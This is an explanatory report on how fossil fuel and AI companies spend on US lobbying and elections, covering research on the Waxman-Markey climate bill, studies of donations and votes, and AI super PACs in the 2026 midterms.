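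Fossil fuel companies also gave money to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, after he had won the presidency. *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026) lists Energy Transfer as the group's second-largest corporate donor, with $12.5 million in the 2026 cycle. The oil producer Continental Resources gave $1 million. Such donations may help win seats in Congress, but they may also help the donors stay in favour with the White House.

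A narrower count, PaidForPolitics' *Energy & climate*, puts environmental groups ahead, with $54 million in the 2026 cycle to the industry's $2.6 million. It includes what oil companies' own political committees gave to campaigns but leaves out company gifts to general Republican super PACs, where most of the industry's money went. Environmental groups do most of their spending under their own names, so the same method captures nearly all of it. On the wider count, the industry outspent them by more than three to one, well short of the ten-to-one advantage Brulle found in lobbying, although he included many more industries on the business side. The industry spent an estimated $80 million on Senate races, two-thirds of it to attack candidates, but by 11 November the main targets had won every contest with a declared result.

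### What the industry asked the Trump administration for

Oil and gas companies spent about $71 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to Inside Climate News, or roughly $140 million a year. At that rate, their lobbying over a two-year election cycle would exceed the $219 million Kirk counted in campaign money. Electric utilities have caught up with them. Bloomberg Government's *US Utility Lobbying Jumps 14% Amid AI Boom, Clean Energy Turmoil* (2025) projected that utilities would spend $150 million in 2025, their most since 2010.

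Transparency International U.S.'s *How Fossil Fuel Industry Influence Continues to Erode US Climate Policy* (2025) describes what two of the trade associations wanted. The American Petroleum Institute published a five-point plan for the new government and lobbied in 2025 on liquefied natural gas exports, offshore leasing, faster permits and the rules on methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines. The American Exploration and Production Council, which represents independent oil and gas producers, concentrated on methane, permits and leases on federal land. During the year, the government moved in the industry's direction on several of these issues, for example by repealing a federal fee on methane emissions.

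Individual companies made narrower requests. ConocoPhillips, which is developing the large Willow oil project in the National Petroleum Reserve in Alaska, lobbied for the repeal of a 2024 rule that protected parts of the reserve. Other producers lobbied on the tax treatment of drilling in the 2025 budget bill. The tax requests fit Stigler's account of an industry seeking money from the state. Most of the other requests were for fewer or weaker rules, as Carpenter and Moss would expect, and concerned matters few voters will ever hear about, such as permit deadlines and the details of methane rules.

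## How much did fossil fuel lobbying change what governments did?

Lobbying probably made the Waxman-Markey bill, the most ambitious American climate bill, less likely to pass, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The best available estimate is that company lobbying of all kinds cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 per cent to 42 per cent. Research on other issues mostly finds a weak link between money and results. Since 2010, the party in power has explained the direction of American climate policy better than the industry's spending has.

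### Why spending is a poor guide to influence

Public records of donations and votes don't show whether a donation changed a vote. Suppose an oil company gives $10,000 to a senator who later votes against a carbon tax. The donation may have swayed the vote, or the company may have chosen a senator who already opposed the tax or a near-certain winner whose goodwill it wanted. The senator may also represent a state with many oil workers, which would explain both the donation and the vote.

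The effect of lobbying is even harder to judge because both sides do it. If supporters and opponents of a bill each spend $50 million and their efforts cancel out, the money seems to have had no effect, even though either side might have lost badly if it had spent nothing.

A government may also give way to an industry that hasn't lobbied it, for example because a governor fears that a mine will close. *Climate policy conflict in the U.S. states*, a review of research, reports that states which come to depend on fossil fuel companies for jobs and taxes tend to make concessions to them.

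### The Waxman-Markey bill

The Waxman-Markey bill would have cut American greenhouse gas emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 per cent below it by 2050. It relied mainly on *cap and trade*, in which the government issues a shrinking number of emission permits and companies buy and sell them. The Senate gave up on a similar bill in July 2010, a year after the House passed Waxman-Markey. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to estimate how much lobbying contributed to this failure in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019).

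They first had to find out which companies would have gained from the bill and which would have lost. Companies' own statements are unreliable, so they used two markets instead. On Intrade, a betting website, people could trade a contract that paid out if a cap-and-trade law passed by the end of 2010. If a contract that might pay $1 cost 40 cents, bettors were putting the chance at roughly 40 per cent. Meng and Rode compared changes in this price with changes in companies' share prices. Meng (2014), in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, an earlier working paper, sets out the method, which in simplified form is

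r = γ × Δθ + n + e

where r is the return on a company's shares over two days, Δθ is the change in the bill's chances, n is the return one would expect from ordinary market movements, and e is noise. The unknown, γ, is the fraction of its value that the company would gain or lose if the bill became law. For example, suppose the bill's chances rise from 40 to 50 per cent and an oil company's shares fall by 0.3 per cent more than the market would lead one to expect. Then γ is −0.3 per cent divided by 0.1, or −3 per cent. If the company is worth $100 billion, it stands to lose $3 billion.

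Meng and Rode then matched these gains and losses to lobbying records. Companies with more at stake spent more, whether they stood to gain or lose. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, names General Electric and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric among the big spenders that stood to gain, and Marathon Oil, Ford, Boeing and Walmart among the expected losers. The University of Chicago reports that the expected winners outspent the expected losers, but Gabbatiss describes the sums as comparable.

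The last step was a game-theoretic model in which each company decides how much to lobby, knowing that others are lobbying too. In such a model, a company keeps spending until another dollar would bring it less than a dollar in expected value. If a company with $1 billion at stake stops at $2 million, its last dollar presumably shifted the odds by about one in a billion, since a shift of that size is worth $1 to it. With data on enough companies' stakes and budgets, one can estimate how strongly each side's spending moved the odds. Meng and Rode concluded that companies that stood to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively, by enough to outweigh the larger budgets of those that stood to gain. They put the bill's chances at 55 per cent without any lobbying and 42 per cent with it.

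To express this in money, they drew on earlier research that put the worldwide damage from failing to enact the bill at $467 billion in 2018 dollars:

0.13 × $467 billion ≈ $60 billion

This is an expected cost. The actual damage was the full $467 billion if lobbying caused the bill to fail, and zero if the bill would have failed anyway. The bill's chance of passing fell by 13 percentage points, almost a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. Some summaries misreport this as "13 percent".

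### How far to trust the 13 points

Meng and Rode inferred the effect of lobbying from what companies spent, and did not observe any senator changing sides. They assumed that managers knew roughly what their lobbying was achieving and budgeted accordingly. The inference fails if companies lobby out of habit or because their rivals do.

The betting market was also tiny, with only 143 people trading the contract and trades totalling $190,000. Meng found that leaving out quiet days, or days when the two largest traders were active, made little difference to the estimated cost to firms. He also found good evidence that investors were following the details of the bill. The bill promised free permits to manufacturers in sectors whose energy use was above a set threshold, and companies just above it did about 6 per cent better than those just below.

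The claim that losers lobbied more effectively is more doubtful. In the 2014 working paper, Meng found no statistically significant difference in effectiveness between the two sides. If they had been equally effective, the winners' larger budgets should have helped the bill, or at least not harmed it. So both the direction and the size of the result depend on a difference that the earlier analysis did not detect. The estimates also changed between versions of the study. Another version, whose abstract appears on Rode's page, put the effect at up to 12 points and the cost at $45 billion.

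Still, the losers plausibly had an advantage, because they needed fewer votes. Supporters needed 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, the Senate's procedure for blocking a vote, so opponents needed only 41. Meng and Rode suggest that the losers may also have organised better, known more about the bill's consequences or lobbied on related issues, but they can't tell which from their data.

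The 13 points are the net effect of all company lobbying, including lobbying by the bill's supporters. If the model is right, opponents alone must have lowered the bill's chances by more than 13 points. But opponents included an aircraft maker and a supermarket chain, and the estimate doesn't separate out coal, oil and gas companies. In *Political lobbying and climate policy*, Meng lists other troubles the bill faced: the loss of the Democrats' sixtieth Senate seat after Ted Kennedy's death, President Obama's decision to put health care first, and the rise of the Tea Party movement.

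Meng also says that companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14 per cent of all federal lobbying spending at the time. This looks too high, because Brulle estimates that organisations of every kind spent $715.5 million on all climate lobbying in 2009 and 2010. Meng and Rode's figure covers only companies and one bill, and their records begin in mid-2009, according to emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*. The discrepancy probably comes from lobbying reports that list several subjects. Brulle divided the cost of these reports among their subjects, whereas Meng's working paper counted the full cost of every report that mentioned the bill, and reached $1.5 billion. None of these totals precisely measures what companies spent on the bill, and most of the money came from outside the fossil fuel sector.

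Meng and Rode also modelled how Congress might have improved the bill's chances. The bill already gave away about 60 per cent of its permits over its lifetime, partly to win support. Giving more free permits to the companies it hurt would have reduced their losses and therefore their reason to lobby. In the model, giving each company permits in line with its expected loss worked better than dividing them equally among the losers or among all companies. The government would be buying off opponents with permits it could have sold. The public might still benefit if the alternative was no law, but every company would have a reason to exaggerate its losses. Meng and Rode also concede that openly picking winners and losers could be unpopular.

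### Do donations follow votes?

Campaign donations raise the same problem of cause and effect, but the order of events helps somewhat. Goldberg, Marlon and colleagues (2020), in *Oil and gas companies invest in legislators that vote against the environment*, tested whether the environmental votes of members of Congress predicted later donations from oil and gas companies, or donations predicted later votes. They used data from 14 pairs of consecutive elections between 1990 and 2018, and measured votes by the 0-to-100 scores that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives each member.

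In 13 of the 14 comparisons, the more often members had voted against environmental measures, the more money they received in the next election cycle. On average, an environmental voting score 10 points lower brought an extra $1,700. Evidence that money changed later votes was much weaker. The link was statistically significant in only 2 of the 14 comparisons, and in the stronger of those, $10,000 in donations was associated with a fall of only about one point in a member's score.

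These results make simple vote-buying look unlikely. They don't rule out influence, because a legislator who expects friendly votes to bring in money has a reason to cast them, although $1,700 is a small incentive. A larger limitation is that Goldberg and colleagues could only study members who stayed in office. If the industry's money helps a friendly candidate beat a hostile one, Congress votes differently without anyone having changed their mind. The study also covers only donations to members, whereas most of the industry's election money now goes to parties and outside groups.

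The pattern may not hold in every industry. *Cannabis industry campaign expenditures in Colorado, 2005–2021* reports that state legislators who had received more cannabis money before a session voted more often as the industry's trade group wanted. Donations may sway state legislators more easily than members of Congress, since $10,000 is a much bigger share of a state campaign's budget. But here too, donors may have given to legislators who already agreed with them.

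### Why the richer side often loses

Across many issues, donations explain little about how members of Congress vote. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, reviewed nearly 40 studies of donations from political action committees, the regulated funds through which companies and unions give to candidates. About three-quarters of the results showed either no significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. In their own analysis of the House from 1978 to 1994, an extra $60,000 from business committees moved a member's US Chamber of Commerce score by at most 2 points out of 100, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican moved it by more than 30. When they compared each member's scores only with that member's scores in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

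Ansolabehere and colleagues also asked, as the economist Gordon Tullock had in 1972, why companies give so little if donations buy policy. The oil and gas industry gave $33.6 million in the 2000 elections, while federal energy subsidies were worth about $1.7 billion a year. If the donations had secured the subsidies, every dollar would have returned about $50 a year, and any sensible company would have given much more. Yet 40 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee. They concluded that most donors give for the satisfaction of taking part, much as they give to charity, and that millions of small donors leave politicians less dependent on organised interests.

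That last argument is weaker now, because it was made seven years before *Citizens United* allowed companies unlimited outside spending. Its evidence also covers only donations, and interest groups were already spending about ten times as much on lobbying.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington and found that resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful lobbying efforts. In *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), a paper from the same project, the side with more resources won between 45 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on the measure of resources.

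One of their cases was a 3 per cent tax on telephone bills, which Congress introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Phone companies recruited consumer groups and other allies to get it abolished, and nobody organised to defend it. The House voted for repeal in 2000 with only two members against, but the Senate had other priorities and let the bill lapse. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that would have paid for repeal had gone.

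Leech and colleagues give two main reasons why money mattered so little. Rich groups often worked alongside poor ones, so the two sides of an issue tended to have similar resources. And when one side started spending heavily, its rivals usually did too. The fight over Waxman-Markey, with General Electric on one side and Marathon Oil on the other, fits this description.

A study of attempts to change policy misses whatever an industry has already won. Baumgartner and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of the lobbying campaigns they followed changed nothing, but they stress that existing policy reflects past inequalities of power. The United States had no national limit on greenhouse gas emissions for most of the period since the 1980s, so American fossil fuel companies needed only to prevent change.

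The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) offers another reply by distinguishing a few entrenched interest groups from everyone else. Those few may still tend to get what they want even if total spending on the two sides cancels out. The Sunlight Foundation uses this distinction to reconcile the work of Baumgartner and colleagues with the political scientist Martin Gilens's finding that the positions of the most powerful interest groups help to predict which policies the government adopts. On this view, adding up dollars is the wrong way to look for the influence of an organisation like the American Petroleum Institute.

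### The climate laws of 2022 and 2025

In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, which committed an estimated $370 billion to energy and climate measures, mostly through tax credits. Every Senate Democrat voted for it, every Senate Republican voted against it, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie. In July 2025 the Republicans, who by then held the presidency and both chambers, repealed much of it. The Senate again split 50–50, no Democrat voted for repeal, and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie. Judging by these votes alone, one could predict American climate policy from election results without considering lobbying.

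Party control alone does not easily explain the details of climate legislation. The Democrats failed to pass a climate law with about 60 senators in 2009 but passed one with 50 in 2022. By then they had switched to a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority and had given up on capping emissions. The 2022 law mostly paid companies to build clean energy, which created many winners and few losers, much as the free emissions permits in the 2009 bill would have done. It also increased a tax credit for capturing carbon dioxide, which several oil companies wanted, and tied new wind and solar leases on federal land and waters to continued oil and gas leasing.

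The Democrats needed the vote of Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who had already forced them to drop a plan to penalise utilities that were slow to add clean power. Manchin had shot a copy of the cap-and-trade bill with a rifle in an advertisement for his 2010 Senate campaign. He represented a coal state, had earned money from a family coal business, and received large donations from energy companies. Any of these could explain his position, and researchers can't separate their effects by studying one senator.

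The 2025 law ended the tax credits for electric cars and set early deadlines for wind and solar projects, but kept the credit for carbon capture. It also lowered royalties on federal oil and gas, required more lease sales, and treated drillers more favourably under the corporate minimum tax. Wind and solar developers were also a concentrated interest, with large investments in Republican districts, but they lost. Party control explains the repeal better than lobbying does. Lobbying probably had more to do with the tax treatment of drilling costs, which drew little public attention.

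### The endangerment finding

In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Two years later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that they endanger public health and welfare. This *endangerment finding* obliged the agency to limit emissions from new vehicles, and it supported later rules for other sources. In February 2026 the EPA rescinded the finding and the vehicle limits that rested on it, arguing that the Act does not let it regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change. Health and environmental groups challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington. Unless the courts overturn the decision, new cars and lorries face no federal greenhouse gas limits, and a future government would need a new finding or a new law from Congress to restore them.

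Ending the endangerment finding required a Republican president, but that alone was not enough, since Donald Trump's first administration left the finding alone. By his second term, the Supreme Court had become much less willing to let agencies use old statutes to address new problems. Industry pressure does not explain the decision well, because the administration went further than simple industry capture would predict. The American Petroleum Institute supported ending the finding for vehicles, but not for fixed sources such as power plants and refineries. Big companies had some reason for caution, because federal authority over emissions had helped them fend off lawsuits.

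Party also predicts what members of Congress say about climate change more strongly than fossil fuel donations or local fossil fuel jobs do. *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* (Coan, Malla and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to identify claims that challenge climate science or policy, such as that solutions cost too much, in three decades of congressional speeches that mentioned climate change. With other factors held constant, the predicted chance that a speech contained such a claim was 9.5 per cent for a Republican and 0.77 per cent for a Democrat. Donations and local jobs predicted these claims only weakly. Among Republicans alone, the effect of donations was too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

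These comparisons can't show why the Republican Party holds its position. Its presidential candidate in 2008, John McCain, supported cap and trade. In the following years hundreds of politicians, nearly all Republicans, signed a pledge to oppose any climate law that raised government revenue. The pledge came from Americans for Prosperity, a campaign group founded and funded by the Koch brothers, whose company owned refineries and pipelines. If such pressure moved the whole party, it may have been the industry's most important influence on climate policy. In a statistical model that controls for party, that influence would appear as an effect of party.

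## How much have AI companies spent on US politics, and what did the money achieve?

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, on top of what the companies spend on lobbying. The election money seems to have achieved little. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and the candidates they backed lost most of the close general elections. The industry may have gained more from gifts that bring it closer to the White House, and from legislators' fear of attack advertisements, but the evidence for both is circumstantial.

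### Lobbying

Four years ago Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists, and they still spend much less than the older technology companies. The figures below come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, which covers 2025, and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), both by Issue One, a bipartisan group that campaigns for political reform.

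| Company | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $16.62 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | about $3 million |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | not in the count | $1.97 million |

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, spent nearly eight times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2024. Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic, which asks for stricter rules, now spends more on lobbying than OpenAI, whose president has funded the campaign for lighter ones. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first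 half of 2026 and OpenAI $2.22 million.

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together at about $7.5 million for the same quarter, 22 per cent more than in the second. POGO's figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's add up to $4.4 million. POGO seems to count more spending than Issue One does, so the upward trend is more reliable than either total.

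The filings don't show how much of this money went to lobbying on AI. Meta lists AI as a lobbying priority alongside privacy, children's safety, competition and the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, so AI accounts for only part of its $26 million. AI also accounts for only part of Google's and Microsoft's spending. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI, so nearly all of their spending counts as AI lobbying.

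Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* searched the filings of outside lobbying firms for terms such as "machine learning", "GPU" and "smart glasses" to estimate spending on AI lobbying. The firms earned almost $130 million in 2025 from the work described in matching filings. This total overstates AI lobbying by including the whole fee when a filing mentions AI among other subjects, and understates it by leaving out the companies' own in-house lobbyists.

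Many of the clients were not AI companies. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that software and services companies employed 1,448, or 30 per cent, of the lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to stop developers from training models on music without permission, paid lobbyists more than $1 million. The songwriters' society ASCAP paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. On copyright, at least, AI developers face opponents who are also organised and rich, which makes the issue interest-group politics in Wilson's scheme.

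The two specialist developers' lobbying budgets are small compared with that of the oil and gas industry, which spent about $71 million in the first half of 2025, and with what the companies have at stake. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. If a law would cut the value of such a company by 1 per cent, or $10 billion, lowering the law's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10 million, more than three times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2025. Tullock's puzzle about why companies spend so little applies here. Either managers doubt that more lobbyists would shift the odds even that far, or something other than cost limits them, such as the bad publicity that heavy lobbying attracts.

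### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, the larger of the two main super PAC networks, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in AI, gave it $25 million each (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network supports Republicans through a super PAC called American Mission and Democrats through one called Think Big. Its offshoot, Build American AI, buys advertisements about policy instead of candidates (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025).

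Public First began a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards and also has one arm for each party. Anthropic is its most important backer. Earle (2026) reports in the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that the company gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, part of the network. But Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million. The restriction probably matters less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for a group's staff and policy campaigns, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

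Meta put $65 million into two committees of its own, the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, to elect state candidates friendly to the technology industry. According to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026), Meta wanted to counter what it saw as a flood of burdensome state AI bills. *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that Meta took back $25 million of this in October 2026, leaving $40 million. Google also spent heavily on California's state elections, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026).

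These sums appear in the press in several forms that are easy to confuse.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than $200 million | What the two networks said by July 2026 that they had raised |
| More than $180 million | What AI companies, executives and investors had given to affiliated groups by September 2026 |
| More than $125 million | What Leading the Future's network had raised by May 2026 |
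| $79 million | What AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $250 million | What AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent together |
| $40 million | What Meta left in its state committees |

The first figure comes from *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), a CNBC article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. According to the article, the two networks had spent only $44 million of the money by the end of June, on 40 candidates. Some of the remainder presumably went on staff and policy advertising, which don't count as spending for or against a candidate. Announced totals can also include promises. For example, Leading the Future had expected $50 million from the Brockmans and received half.

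The Campaign Legal Center, a group that works for stricter campaign finance law, argues in its study that a tiny number of AI donors are drowning out ordinary voters. The $180 million it counts includes gifts to both supporters and opponents of regulation. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by late June, groups that wanted more safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections, and groups that wanted fewer had spent $22 million. The claim that all the money opposes regulation, which one campaigner made to POGO in October, is wrong, though it is fair to object that billionaires and companies pay for both sides.

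### Where the money goes next

A super PAC must report whom it pays, as well as its donors. This lets the public see, for example, whether the consultant who makes a super PAC's advertisements also works for the candidate in them, which could indicate illegal coordination. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that American Mission and Think Big had evaded this rule.

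According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), two AI super PACs had each directed more than 90 per cent of their spending to a Delaware company, over $10 million in all that year. Both companies were registered on the same day in 2025, and their official addresses were mail centres. If such a company then hires pollsters, advertising buyers and text-message firms, the super PAC's filings show only its payment to the company. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) argues that neither company looks like a genuine, independent supplier.

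By late October, more than $30 million had gone through new Delaware companies, according to calculations by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's questions. The complaint remains an allegation, and it concerns who received the money, since the super PACs did name their donors.

The Campaign Legal Center wants political groups to disclose more about where their money comes from and where it goes. That would deal directly with the Delaware payments and could also expose the donors behind advocacy groups on both sides of the AI dispute. The center also wants Congress to tighten the rules that keep outside groups independent of candidates, and the commission to enforce them. Enforcement may be the weakest point even under existing law, because the commission needs four votes to act and no more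 than three of its six members may belong to the same party. The center's third proposal is to overturn the legal framework, built on *Citizens United*, that lets companies and individuals spend without limit. That would reduce the sums spent, but it needs a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court willing to reverse itself, so it is much less likely.

### New York's 12th District

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for large AI developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat him. Rogelberg counts $19 million from groups that supported him. Stan attributes about $15 million of that to Public First. Bores came second to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent of the vote.

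Bores's defeat was a win for Leading the Future and an expensive loss for Public First, but the winner, Lasher, was also a critic of the industry. He had campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. On election night he told both companies that he would not take direction from them, and he later endorsed what he called "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

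The money may not even have decided who won. Lasher was the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. The side that outspent its rival by more than two to one lost, which would be surprising if advertising had been the main influence on the race. Bores told The Intercept that the attacks had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If he was right, Leading the Future's spending drew attention to an issue on which most voters disagree with it.

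### The general election

After the primaries the networks became more cautious. Sledge analysed federal filings in late October and found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

The network's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it backed the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" in a year when the industry's building projects had become unpopular.

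White, who runs a tracker of technology money in elections, published results for twelve competitive races the morning after the vote. AI groups had spent money in at least nine of them. The seven with the most AI money are these:

| Race | AI group's position | AI group's spending | Outcome for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.1–4.8 million | Lost |
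| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (Republican) | just over $1 million | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | $960,000 | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (Republican) | $810,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance against Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $612,000 | Won |
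| Colorado 8th District | Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | Won |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary | $509,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican), in the primary | $263,000 | Won |

The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and the Guardrails Alliance campaigns for stronger regulation. Both main networks backed losing candidates. Nearly every group that backed a Republican lost, and both groups that attacked a Republican won. Preferences on AI policy don't explain this pattern. Democrats did very well in the close races that year, so the results mostly reflect which party each AI group picked. They suggest that a few million dollars can't overcome a national swing, but they don't show whether the money moved the vote by a point or two.

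AI money may have had more effect in primaries, where voters can't choose by party and a newcomer may be almost unknown. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission helped three candidates win crowded Republican primaries in Texas. One of them, Gober, had received about $747,000 of support by late February, nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf. Spending in a safe seat can still matter, because the primary effectively decides who wins it. However, American Mission may have chosen candidates who were already ahead.

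### Why a win rate says little

Both AI networks have backed many winning candidates, as has Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network. Leading the Future's donors followed Fairshake's strategy of raising a huge fund, supporting allies in both parties, and attacking a few critics to deter others. After the 2026 elections, a Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 per cent.

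White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated these races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won 74 out of 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 out of 18 competitive races. (These add up to 84 wins in 92 races, slightly fewer than Fairshake claimed.) The overall rate is an average of the two, weighted by the number of races of each kind:

win rate = (74/92 × 100%) + (18/92 × 56%) ≈ 80% + 11% = 91%

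Fairshake could have lost all 18 competitive races and still advertised a win rate of 80 per cent. If coin tosses had decided those races, it would have won about nine, for an overall rate of 90 per cent. Its actual result differed from that by one race, or about one percentage point. Small donations to another 308 certain winners would have raised the rate to 98 per cent without changing who sits in Congress.

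Even the 10 wins out of 18 are hard to interpret. Chance alone would often produce seven to eleven wins. Some of the 18 races were primaries with several candidates, in which a random pick would win less than half the time, so Fairshake may have done somewhat better than chance. It may also be good at spotting likely winners. A more useful score would compare each result with the candidate's chances before the spending, so that a win by a candidate with a 30 per cent chance would count far more than a win by one with a 95 per cent chance.

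Fairshake's record looks much worse when measured by dollars instead of races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losing candidates. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio in 2026, and he won. Fairshake had claimed credit when Brown lost his seat in 2024. We should be wary of judging the money's effect from either result, because Republicans had a good year in 2024 and a bad one in 2026.

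Roughly $170 million of the $250 million that headlines describe as "crypto and AI" spending was crypto money, including everything spent in Ohio. The AI groups spent far less, and a much smaller share of their money went to close general election races.

### The donors lose heart

Brockman said he had given to Leading the Future in a personal capacity. Many OpenAI employees saw it as an attempt by their leaders to block regulation, and objected. In June 2026 the company said publicly that no outside political group represented its views. Ten days later Brockman wrote to staff that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become, and that he had no plans to give more. He never gave the second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) recounts that he never announced the decision publicly and that The New York Times reported it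 only at the end of September. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, which later spent against candidates Leading the Future supported.

Ron Conway, an investor and prominent Democratic donor who had helped fund Leading the Future, also came to regret his gift, according to an aide. The network reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

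Hashim and Irwin (2026) argue in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the network misjudged public opinion, because voters wanted AI regulation and no amount of money could overcome that. They also note that Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, even though the network had raised its money to discourage regulation. Hashim and Irwin are not neutral, since their newsletter's reporting helped to stir up the staff revolt, but the filings support their account of the money.

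Olson's theory does not account for this kind of failure. Leading the Future organised easily because three rich donors could supply most of its money. Its difficulty was that an AI company depends on a few thousand scarce employees, who can leave and in this case could also fund the opposition. Brockman's donation also caused trouble inside his own company.

Public ties to AI money also became a liability for candidates. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements attacking technology companies or promising to hold them to account. It found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. One of the recent advertisements, in North Carolina's 1st District, attacked Buckhout for her support from an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies, and many of the advertisements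 were about data centres or Elon Musk rather than AI rules. Still, candidates poll messages before choosing them, and few would have expected this one to work a couple of years earlier.

### What the election results could miss

A super PAC can influence policy without winning elections if legislators change their behaviour to avoid becoming its target. Election results don't show this effect when, for example, a legislator decides not to introduce a bill for fear of being attacked. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune that both AI networks were partly sending a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future's message was that anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input could expect attacks, while Public First's was that they could count on its support.

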